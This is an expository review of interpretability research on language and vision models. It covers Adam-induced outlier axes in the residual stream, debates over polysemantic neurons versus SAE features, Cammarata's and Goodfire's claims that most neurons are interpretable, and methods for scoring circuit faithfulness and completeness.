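The residual stream has special axes, which is odd because one can rotate the stream and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate without changing any output, as with an attention head's values. A large feature should therefore point in an arbitrary direction and be spread thinly over all the axes. In a stream with 1,280 axes, its component along each axis would be about 1/36 of its size.

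Real models look nothing like this. The researcher Tim Dettmers found that a few axes in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier axes. They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest:

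$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{mean}\big((x_i - \bar{x})^4\big)}{\text{mean}\big((x_i - \bar{x})^2\big)^2}$$

If features pointed in random directions, the activation values would follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Adding one value of 20 to 1,279 values that follow a standard bell curve raises the kurtosis to about 74. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but after they were randomly rotated, it was almost exactly 3.

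Elhage and colleagues considered two possible causes of the outliers. The first was the normalization step before each block, which treats the network's own axes slightly differently from rotated ones. They replaced it with a version that treats them all the same, and the outliers remained. The second was rounding. Computers lose precision when they add large and small numbers together, so a model might benefit from keeping large features on separate axes. But rotating a trained model barely changed its predictions.

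Their most informative experiment inserted a fixed random rotation between the stream and the blocks during training. With one rotation for all blocks, the outliers appeared along the axes the blocks compute in, not those the stream stores its values in. With a different rotation for each read and write, the outliers almost disappeared, so the blocks seem to build them jointly by working along the same axes. Both models performed as well as an ordinary one, so the network doesn't need the outliers.

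### How the optimizer could create them

That left the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient $g$, the direction in which the error rises fastest. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales each weight's change separately:

$$\text{gradient descent: } \Delta w_i = -\eta\, g_i \qquad\qquad \text{Adam: } \Delta w_i = -\eta\, \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \epsilon}$$

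Here $\eta$ is the step size, $m_i$ is a running average of the gradient for weight $i$, $v_i$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Say the first gradient is (4, 3). Gradient descent moves along −(4, 3), but Adam divides each entry by its own size and moves along −(1, 1). On axes rotated by 37 degrees, the same gradient is (5, 0), so Adam moves along −(1, 0), which is the direction −(4, 3) on the original axes. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of gradient descent. As *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) points out, two transformers that differ only by a rotation of the stream will give identical outputs throughout training with gradient descent, but not with Adam.

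Elhage and colleagues suspected, but did not prove, that the Adam optimizer causes a privileged basis. To test this, Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer LM residual stream*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With gradient descent, it stayed near zero, though training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The longer training can't easily explain the missing outliers, since they grew over time with Adam. The result is clear, but it comes from only one small model.

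*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) sorts nine optimizers into those that depend on the axes, including Adam, and those that don't, such as Muon. It also finds that Adam depends on the axes inside an attention head, where the architecture itself doesn't favor any axes for the values. If Adam is responsible for the special axes that de Varda and colleagues found, their rotation gap should shrink in models trained with Muon.

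A network's own axes seem to help Adam. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam performs worse when researchers rotate all of a model's weights together, and that the drop is smaller when they rotate each layer separately. This is consistent with the results of Elhage and colleagues, who rotated only the activations passing between the residual stream and the blocks.

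Kurtosis can show that some axes have unusually large values, but it doesn't show that those axes match concepts. *S2D* (2026), a paper on compressing models, treats these values as mostly a by-product of optimization that can be removed without hurting performance.

Outliers alone might produce part of the rotation gap. If one of 768 axes has a standard deviation 20 times that of each of the others, a random rotation spreads it over all of them, and it then makes up about a third of the variance on a typical axis. Every other match gets worse, even if the remaining 767 native axes are no better than random ones. De Varda and colleagues left out tokens with enormous activations because they inflated the results, so the concern is real. Rotating only the ordinary axes and leaving the outliers in place would show how much of the gap remains.

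De Varda and colleagues suggest how the axes of the residual stream could acquire meaning. The Adam optimizer separately adjusts each weight connecting an MLP neuron to a residual axis. If an axis ends up getting most of its input from a few neurons, it will respond to roughly what they respond to, and those neurons may well have counterparts in other models. Researchers could test this by checking whether the residual axes that match best across models are the ones fed by well-matched neurons. If they are, the residual axes get their special status from the MLP neurons, and the neurons are the better place to look for it.

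## What it shows when one neuron responds to unrelated things

According to Cammarata, the most famous polysemantic neuron is in the image classifier InceptionV1 and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cats and cars seem to have nothing in common, so the neuron appeared to have no meaning of its own, and the network's last layer seemed to be full of similar neurons. Researchers concluded from cases like this that neurons could not be the units, and that they would have to train a second network, such as an SAE, to find the units.

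Superposition, the usual explanation, makes such a neuron even harder to interpret. If a network puts two concepts on one neuron merely because they rarely appear together, many other pairs would have worked equally well. We would then learn almost nothing about how the network handles cats or cars from knowing that one neuron responds to both.

But a person decides whether two things are unrelated, usually after looking at the few inputs that activate the neuron most. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning. They may require that the unit fire on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play one causal role, or resist division into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The cat-and-car neuron doesn't seem to fire on a coherent set of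 inputs, but it might still play one causal role if later layers use it the same way for cats and cars.

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron's apparent meaning could change with the dataset too. Shone and Dunlap list this among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons, but it is a poor reason to switch to directions, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same problem with them. The finding also doesn't show that the neuron has several meanings. If a neuron responds to anything V-shaped, someone with pet photographs might call it a cat neuron, and someone with street scenes might call it a car neuron. Both would be wrong, even though the neuron has one meaning.

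### A V shape and a front view

Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron actually detects V shapes. In his October 2026 essay, he therefore rejects a conclusion he helped establish in *Zoom In*.

高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of the essay for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes the evidence. Besides cats and cars, the neuron responds to the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from fireboats. Round things, such as balls and wheels, push it the other way. (InceptionV1 uses ReLUs, so these negative values exist only before the nonlinear step.)

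The flames are the most useful example, because a neuron that merely combined a cat detector with a car detector would not be expected to respond to them. Still, a list of examples is weaker evidence than researchers have for the curve detectors, which they tested by drawing artificial curves and checking the weights. Photographs also contain many Vs, in collars, roofs and branches, and "V shape" is a good description only if most of these Vs activate the neuron.

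Researchers saw cats partly because of feature visualization, a method that starts from a meaningless image and adjusts its pixels until a neuron responds as strongly as possible. The training pictures include many cats and dogs, so the method tends to add fur and whiskers whether or not they are needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team constrained the method to follow the activation patterns that real pictures produce, and they looked at what suppresses a neuron as well as what excites it.

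The other famous case is a circuit that Olah and Cammarata found in 2019, in which a car detector appeared to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. On the new account, as 高 reports it, the "dog" neurons detect things that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Most such things in the training pictures are dogs, but some are the fronts of cars. The signal then goes to separate circuits for cars and dogs.

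Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the combination that was supposed to encode the car, and that nobody, to his knowledge, has published a second circuit of this kind. These points matter more than the reinterpretation of the V-shape neuron because the circuit was the direct evidence that InceptionV1 used superposition. Advocates of superposition therefore lose their best example in a vision network, though InceptionV1 may still use superposition.

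### What better architectures change

According to 高, researchers once thought that only about 5% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were understandable. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and to weak tools, which made the result look worse than it was. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements designed to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easily interpretable.

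This is a good comparison because both networks have the same number of neurons. If the original network had mixed its concepts only because it had too few neurons, the improved network should have mixed them too.

But the last layer is a favorable place to look, because its neurons feed directly into the choice of a class, so the training labels probably push them towards things people have names for. The figure also conflicts with the human tests of Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people found the newest designs slightly harder to predict than InceptionV1. Better visualization tools might explain the difference, but a test in which outsiders predict the activations of the improved network would be more convincing.

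AlexNet, an earlier network, provides some evidence against using neurons as units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations that used neurons were less faithful to what the network does and harder to understand. Bau and colleagues found that randomly rotating AlexNet's channels makes them match concepts less well, but a well-chosen set of directions can apparently do better than neurons. Because AlexNet is an old design, the result doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim about improved designs, but it counts somewhat against his broader claim that networks were never tangled to begin with.

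Cammarata ran an experiment meant to force superposition. Layer 3b of InceptionV1 has 480 neurons, and no residual stream lets information bypass it. Cammarata cut the layer to 10 neurons and trained the network from scratch. If a network packs unrelated concepts together when it runs out of room, this one should have done so. Instead, each of the 10 neurons was interpretable and covered a wider range of features. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two responded to various kinds of circles.

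It isn't clear that superposition predicts anything else. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, packing helps only when concepts are rare, and concepts that tend to occur together can merge. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, so the toy model would roughly lead us to expect a squeezed layer to merge its curve detectors.

Rarer concepts, such as particular models of car, are a fairer test. Cammarata reports that in smaller versions of the improved network, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while in larger versions several more specific neurons replace it. He didn't see unrelated concepts combined in one neuron at any size.

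### How a neuron could grow into unrelated territory

Even in modern networks, some neurons respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by responding to one thing, comes to respond to something similar during training, and then to something similar to that.

In one of his examples, a language-model neuron first detected "iy". It grew to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and then the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't. A researcher who saw only the first and last stages could reasonably call the neuron polysemantic, even though each step makes sense.

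If superposition is the explanation, "iy" could have shared a neuron with any phrase that rarely appears alongside it. Under recursive generalization, the grouping is informative because it reflects connections that were useful to the network.

A chain of sensible steps can lead from one concept to almost any other. 高's example is a neuron that begins with rapeseed flowers, extends to yellow things and to dogs in flower fields, and ends up responding to broccoli. If people would accept 50 things as closely related to any given concept, three steps could reach up to 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 concepts, and an imaginative researcher could connect most pairs.

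Earlier versions of a model, saved during training, can rule out some of these explanations. If the account of the "iy" neuron is right, the neuron should respond to "diy" earlier in training than to "do it yourself". Cammarata says that he has watched neurons develop this way and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He also retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least legible neurons he could find, which were starting to respond to things related to their existing triggers. It would help to know how often a neuron starts responding to something unrelated, since such cases would count against the idea.

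Recursive generalization makes a neuron easier to understand, but the neuron's activation can still be ambiguous. An activation of 5 from the "iy" neuron doesn't show whether the text contained "iy" or "do it yourself", so a later layer can distinguish the two only by using other neurons as well.

Cammarata estimates how common the remaining mixtures are from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. He counts neuron poles, so the positive and negative activations of a neuron are separate:

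| What the neuron pole does | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two results come from different models, tools and definitions of success, so we cannot tell how much of the gap exists because neurons are easier to interpret than people thought.

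Cammarata acknowledges that the newer figures also depend on which weak activations are included. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. An audit might find several functions for this neuron with a low activation threshold, but only one with a high threshold. His tool also marked some of the neuron's activations as unrelated because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". He warns against treating the percentages as precise.

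### Sorting activations by their causes

Tigges and colleagues tested neurons in more detail in a companion paper published in November 2026, using the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of such a model has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token.

They first tested which activations matter by keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts on each token and setting the rest to zero. The model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If so, the vague associations at the *Titanic* neuron's weaker activations may have little effect on the model's predictions.

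Image classifiers seem to be different. In the one that Oikarinen and Weng studied, most of a channel's effect came from outside its strongest activations. Describing only the strongest activations may therefore be adequate for one network but miss most of a unit's effect in another.

A neuron's strong activations can still have several causes. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and how later neurons used it, then grouped activations with similar subcircuits into "modes". The toy layer's first neuron, for example, responds to both the dog and the car. If an earlier movement detector drives it in both cases, and the same later neurons use the result, the two pictures belong to one mode despite looking nothing alike. If fur drives it for the dog and wheels for the car, and different later neurons respond, the neuron has two modes.

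Most of the neurons Tigges and colleagues studied had either one mode or one far more important than the others. The rest had a small number of modes. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but claim that the activations that matter have a few identifiable functions, which a short description can cover.

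Almost any set of activations will form groups of some kind, so the analysis needs a comparison with units that nobody expects to be meaningful. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline for this reason. The results favor neurons in particular only if neurons have fewer or clearer modes than random directions do.

The last part of the study tested written descriptions of neurons. AI agents experimented on each neuron and described it, and a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

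Random text makes for an easy comparison, because even a description as broad as "places in the western United States" would separate passages about Colorado from most other writing. The 95% figure is also less informative for a neuron that rarely fires, because false alarms could far outnumber correct detections, as with the airplane channel in VGG-16.

A simulation test was more demanding. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, had a model guess its activation on each token from the description, and put those guesses in place of the real values. In outline, the score is

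$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{best}}}$$

where each $L$ is a loss and $L_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest loss that such a repair could achieve. If ablation raises the loss to 2.10, the best possible repair brings it back to 2.00, and the guesses bring it to 2.03, the recovery is 0.07/0.10, or 70%. The reported figure was 73%, for text on which the neurons are strongly active.

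This is better evidence than the detection score, because a description has to predict the approximate size of the activation on each token, and errors are weighted by their effect on the model. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is convincing evidence that they understood what drives the neurons at the extremes, though we learn little from it about the weaker activations.

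### Different inputs, one output

Shone and Dunlap start from what a neuron adds to the residual stream. Their "John" neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs (a password-cracking program and the authorship of a Gospel) but simple when judged by its output. The neuron's automated description covers only what activates it and doesn't mention "John".

In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time only about 1% of the time or less. When a neuron responds to unrelated inputs, it may therefore often be because those inputs lead to the same output, as when two switches control one light.

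However, the 1% is a share of cases, not of neurons. Suppose a gated neuron promotes "John" on half of its activations and, with the opposite sign, something about gardening on the other half. Every case would count as clean because the neuron never adds two unrelated concepts at once, but a complete description of it would have to mention both. The result suggests that a neuron usually does one thing at a time, but it doesn't establish that each neuron does only one thing across all its activations.

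Shone and Dunlap also tested the objection that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer. If every layer had its own code, knowing what a neuron's output means in layer 5 wouldn't help us interpret a similar output in layer 20. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is plausible, since all the blocks share one residual stream.

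The remaining objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that they are. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still follow how the model recalls it.

This distinction is sensible, but "related" is a loose standard. A question about the Gospels will activate many neurons to do with religion, and some would look relevant even if they didn't affect the answer. The ablations help by identifying the ones that do.

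Distributed facts also weaken the argument that neurons must be in superposition because a model can know more facts than it has neurons. If each fact depends on a combination of general neurons, it doesn't need a neuron of its own, and there are many more combinations than neurons. For example, 20 neurons can form 1,140 different sets of three.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reaches a similar view from theory. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a model near its full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Another is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do. The smallest GPT-2 has 48 MLP neurons for every dimension of the stream.

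Linsefors also cites VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's parameters into components. VPD finds fewer active MLP components than there are neurons, but a block that packed many extra computations into its neurons would presumably have more components than neurons. If she is right, the research on superposition in the residual stream and the recent results on neurons could both be correct.

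### Larger models and stranger text

The first replies to the Goodfire papers came within weeks. inneratom-ai applied the sparsity test of Tigges and colleagues to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many neurons must stay active on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, meaning those without experts, the necessary share fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token still rose steeply:

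| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Larger models look simpler by percentage but more complicated by count. The count seems more relevant for explaining what a model did on one token. If each neuron took one line to describe, the description for the largest Gemma 3 model would be 286,000 lines long, even without covering how the neurons interact.

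The increase is less alarming for two reasons. First, a larger model usually has a lower loss, so a 2.9% limit is stricter in absolute terms. It allows a rise of about 0.10 from a loss of 3.5, but only 0.07 from a loss of 2.5. Second, the count covers everything the model needs to predict the next token, while a researcher often wants to explain one behavior, which may depend on far fewer neurons.

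The study doesn't test whether the neurons mean anything. A model could use very few neurons per token even if each responded to a mixture of unrelated things, or it could use many neurons with clear meanings. The study challenges the idea that a large network is easy to explain because its activations are sparse, but it isn't evidence for or against Cammarata's estimate of 90%. inneratom-ai plans a separate labeling study to test that.

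In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert, so it may look more selective than it would in a dense model. For example, if the router sends one expert only place names, a neuron there that responds to "Colorado" never receives tokens from a recipe or a line of code.

To test this, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means clustering instead of the router in two mixture-of-experts models. The neurons looked almost as selective on these groups, which suggests that much of their apparent cleanness came from sorting the tokens. Tigges and colleagues used a different model, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the effect may be smaller there.

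How sparse the Goodfire model is also depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues left one expert alone because it is active on every token. If that expert's neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same increase in loss, so the model is still sparse with that expert included, but less so.

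testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, returns to the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues raised, and asks what text lies behind the Goodfire results. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in situations that nobody has seen. An explanation that works on ordinary documents may not help with that, and it should at least tell us more than we could learn by reading the prompt.

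The post suggests several kinds of text on which to repeat the tests:

- prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn on the spot;
- random words strung together;
- rare tokens that make models behave strangely;
- system prompts and other documents that training gives special weight;
- attempts to get around a model's safety training.

The post identifies a real gap, though it reports no experiments and so doesn't show that neurons become harder to read on such text. A neuron's description could be right for almost all of ten billion ordinary tokens and still leave out what the neuron does during an attack on the model. The 95% detection score wouldn't reveal the omission, because random text contains very few attacks. The Colorado neuron's rare tornado mode shows that uncommon roles exist, and they might be common in a different collection of text.

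Some established researchers were blunter. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report that draws on MIT Technology Review. That seems too harsh now that Tigges and colleagues have published measurements, but the essay does present itself as a working hypothesis.

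Outside tests are especially valuable because Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, since researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. His figure contradicts Cammarata's 90% less than it seems to, because Cammarata is counting neuron poles with one main job, while Hilton is talking about the inner workings as a whole. Someone could know what each neuron responds to and still be unable to explain why the network behaves as it does.

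## Which units best account for what the network does

To explain why a language model writes "are" after "The parents", researchers have to find the units that produce the verb and show that the rest of the network contributes little to it. One way to choose between neurons and SAE features is to compare how many of each an accurate explanation needs, and prefer the kind that needs fewer.

### How to score a circuit

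Arora and colleagues, who build circuits from neurons, use two scores that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied to circuits of SAE features. Both scores need a number $m$ for the behavior, such as the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". To switch a unit off, the researchers set it to its average value over a dataset. They then measure $m$ with different parts of the network switched off:

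$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the intact network, $C$ has only the circuit switched on, $\overline{C}$ has everything except the circuit switched on, and $\varnothing$ has everything switched off. Suppose $m$ is 5 for the intact network and 1 with everything off. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If the network without the circuit gives 1.4, the completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

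Both measures are needed because a circuit can be faithful and still leave something out. Suppose two neurons each push the model towards "are" strongly enough on their own. A circuit that contains only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, which reveals the omission, because the other neuron still pushes the model towards "are" when the circuit is off.

The whole network scores perfectly on both, so the scores mean little without the circuit's size. The choice of $m$ matters too. Switched-off units are held at their average values, so they still carry any information the test sentences share. A small, faithful circuit for this $m$ therefore explains why the model prefers "are" to "is", but not how it knows that a verb comes next.

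### What an ablation can establish

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks by Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has a rung for association, one for intervention and one for counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on the next. For verb agreement, the rungs look like this:

| Evidence | What it supports | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association: a unit's activation predicts whether the subject is plural | The subject's number can be read from the unit | The model uses the unit to choose the verb |
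| Intervention: ablating a circuit changes the verb in test sentences | The circuit affects the verb in sentences like these | No other circuit does, or this one works the same way elsewhere |
| Counterfactual: in one sentence, a particular change would have turned "are" into "is" | A claim about that sentence | The same change would work in other sentences |

Joshi and colleagues place two familiar kinds of evidence at the lowest level: how well an SAE reconstructs activations, and how well a description predicts when a feature is active. Circuit discovery is one level higher, but it still doesn't show that the behavior is located only in that circuit. Several explanations may fit the same experiments equally well. For example, a circuit of neurons and a circuit of SAE features could both pass every ablation test for verb agreement. Both descriptions would be accurate, and we would have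 no reason yet to call either the neurons or the features the network's parts.

### The case for SAE features

Marks and colleagues chose SAE features because earlier circuits consisted of attention heads or neurons, which they considered too polysemantic to interpret. The concern is fair, because even a faithful circuit explains little if nobody can say what its units do.

In SHIFT, the main application that Marks and colleagues present, a person interprets the features that a classifier relies on and ablates those that are irrelevant to the task. For example, a classifier of film reviews might rely on a feature for the names of famous directors, which is irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. Ablating the irrelevant features made a classifier generalize better. This is good evidence for the features, because the method works only if they mean roughly what they seem to mean and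 the classifier uses them. Marks and colleagues also built an automatic pipeline that found thousands of circuits for behaviors nobody had specified in advance.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared SAE features with neurons directly. They gave two Gemma 2 models questions about facts, ablated the units that seemed most involved, and measured how much of the right answer's probability disappeared:

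$$\Delta\text{Prob} = \frac{\text{Prob}_{\text{before}} - \text{Prob}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Prob}_{\text{before}}}$$

Ablating SAE features from the residual stream just after the MLP block removed about 85% of the probability, roughly 1.9 times as much as ablating neurons. Ablating a single feature removed about 60%, three times as much as ablating a single neuron. The features were also easier to describe. Predictions based on their descriptions correlated at about 0.6 with the real activations, around four times the figure for neurons. Chen and colleagues erased private information from the models more successfully by editing features than by editing neurons, and did less damage to the models' other abilities.

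The gap is large, but the comparison favors features in several ways. The residual stream contains the output of all the earlier blocks, so removing one of its features can remove information that many neurons supplied. SAE features of the MLP activations are a fairer match for neurons, and they did only about 10% worse than the residual stream features, so they still beat neurons easily.

Even a feature of the MLP activations usually combines many neurons, as Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature did, so ablating it changes many neurons. Chen and colleagues note that one fact can activate 20 or more neurons. Their result shows that a feature does more than a single neuron, but it doesn't show that a feature does more than a small group of neurons. The result also fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, most of them related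 to the fact.

Chen and colleagues also ablate neurons and features differently. They set neurons to zero directly, but to remove a feature they replace the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction without that feature. Errors in the reconstruction may lower the probability of the answer even if the feature is irrelevant. A reconstruction that keeps every feature would be a useful comparison.

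They also tested whether units stay inactive on unrelated facts. They chose five relations and recorded the activations of the units linked to them while varying the share of inputs about those relations from 0% to 100%. The features' average activation rose steadily from near zero, while the neurons' average started well above zero and changed little. But these SAEs set any activation below a learned threshold to zero, and neurons have no such threshold. Some of the difference would probably disappear if the neurons' weak activations were set to zero too.

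### Why neurons had looked worse than they are

Earlier circuit studies found that neurons needed far larger circuits than SAE features did. According to Arora and colleagues, those studies measured neurons in the wrong place, using the entries of the MLP block's output instead of the activations inside the block.

The block computes the neurons' activations $h_i$ and then adds up their output vectors $w_i$:

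$$y = \sum_i h_i\, w_i$$

Each entry of the output $y$ mixes contributions from all the neurons. Suppose that only one neuron matters for a behavior, that its activation is 8, and that its output vector is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). It adds (4, 4, −4, 4) to the output. A researcher can capture this with one unit when working with activations, but needs all four entries when working with the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 entries, and a neuron usually adds a little to most of them.

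Arora and colleagues tested both measuring points on subject-verb agreement in that model, using the benchmark from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The sentences range from "The parents" to ones with another noun between the subject and the verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they found a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural, and scored it on 40 new pairs.

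Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs, even though the model has 3.5 times as many neurons as output entries to choose from. Arora and colleagues suggest that the activations do better because they are a privileged basis and the output entries are not. The earlier work therefore compared SAE features with axes that the architecture gives no particular meaning, and much of the SAEs' advantage came from this choice.

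The measuring point matters for learned units too. A transcoder is a second network, like an SAE, but researchers train it to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing a single layer's activations. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two on a model whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's vectors were closer to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher than for an SAE trained on the block's output. The transcoder can learn what triggers each vector because it also receives the block's input, while the SAE has to infer the vectors from the output alone.

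*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that keeping only an MLP block's strongest activations turns it into a narrow transcoder. A strongly active gated neuron responds to roughly one direction for each sign of its activation and always writes along one line, so it can be compared one to one with a transcoder feature. The paper's subtitle calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise". To the extent that they are, the success of transcoders is also evidence for neurons as units.

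### A better way to find the circuit

Measuring in the right place narrowed the gap between neurons and SAE features. The remaining difference came from how researchers choose which units to put in a circuit.

Nobody can ablate every possible set of neurons, so researchers estimate how much each unit matters and keep the highest-scoring ones. A common estimate, integrated gradients, compares a unit's value $v$ on "The parents" with its value $v'$ on "The parent". It moves the unit from $v'$ to $v$ in $n$ small steps, averages the slope of $m$ along the way, and multiplies by the total change:

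$$\text{score} \approx (v - v') \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{\,v' + \frac{i}{n}(v - v')}$$

This is slow because each step requires a separate backward pass through the network, and the result can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which computes a single slope in a simplified copy of the network. The copy holds attention weights, normalization factors and part of each gate fixed at their values for the current input.

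RelP also avoids counting gated neurons twice. A neuron with a gate reading of 4 and an input reading of 3 has an activation of 11.8. Because the activation is a product, an ordinary calculation of this kind would credit each reading with the full 11.8. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to the neuron's activation.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the number of neurons needed was now about the same as the number of SAE features. A neuron at two positions in a sentence counts twice, so the number of distinct neurons may be even smaller. Similar experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported the conclusion, as did tests without matched pairs of sentences.

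RelP helped SAEs trained on MLP outputs only slightly and didn't help residual stream SAEs. Even if it seems chosen to suit neurons, it can't make a bad circuit look good, because the final scores come from ablations in the original network. A poor method can still miss a good circuit, so every reported circuit size is an upper limit. Somebody may yet find a method that shrinks the circuits found for SAE features, as RelP did for neurons.

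The count also somewhat favored SAE circuits, because Arora and colleagues counted an SAE's whole reconstruction error as a single unit in the circuit if it was important enough. That one unit can hold thousands of numbers that nobody has interpreted.

The figure of 200 makes the circuits look simpler than they are. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most important neurons to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. Agreement in short template sentences is also one of the easiest behaviors to isolate, because the model only has to choose between two forms of a verb.

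Arora and colleagues tested a Llama model on a question that takes two steps, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Researchers at Anthropic had already traced such questions in a different model with transcoder features and found separate steps for Texas and Austin. Arora and colleagues used RelP to find 257 important neurons in the Llama model, then picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same groups as the transcoder features, including groups for Texas, for saying a capital and for saying "Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.

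One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 questions of this type, and changing its activation could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state in most of them. This is strong evidence that the model uses that neuron. The diagram of 23 neurons is weaker evidence, because it leaves out the other 234 and the researchers chose the 23 partly because they were easy to describe. Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

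### Searching for groups without choosing a task

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) first identified groups of neurons and then investigated what they do, rather than starting from tasks that people had thought of, such as verb agreement and state capitals.

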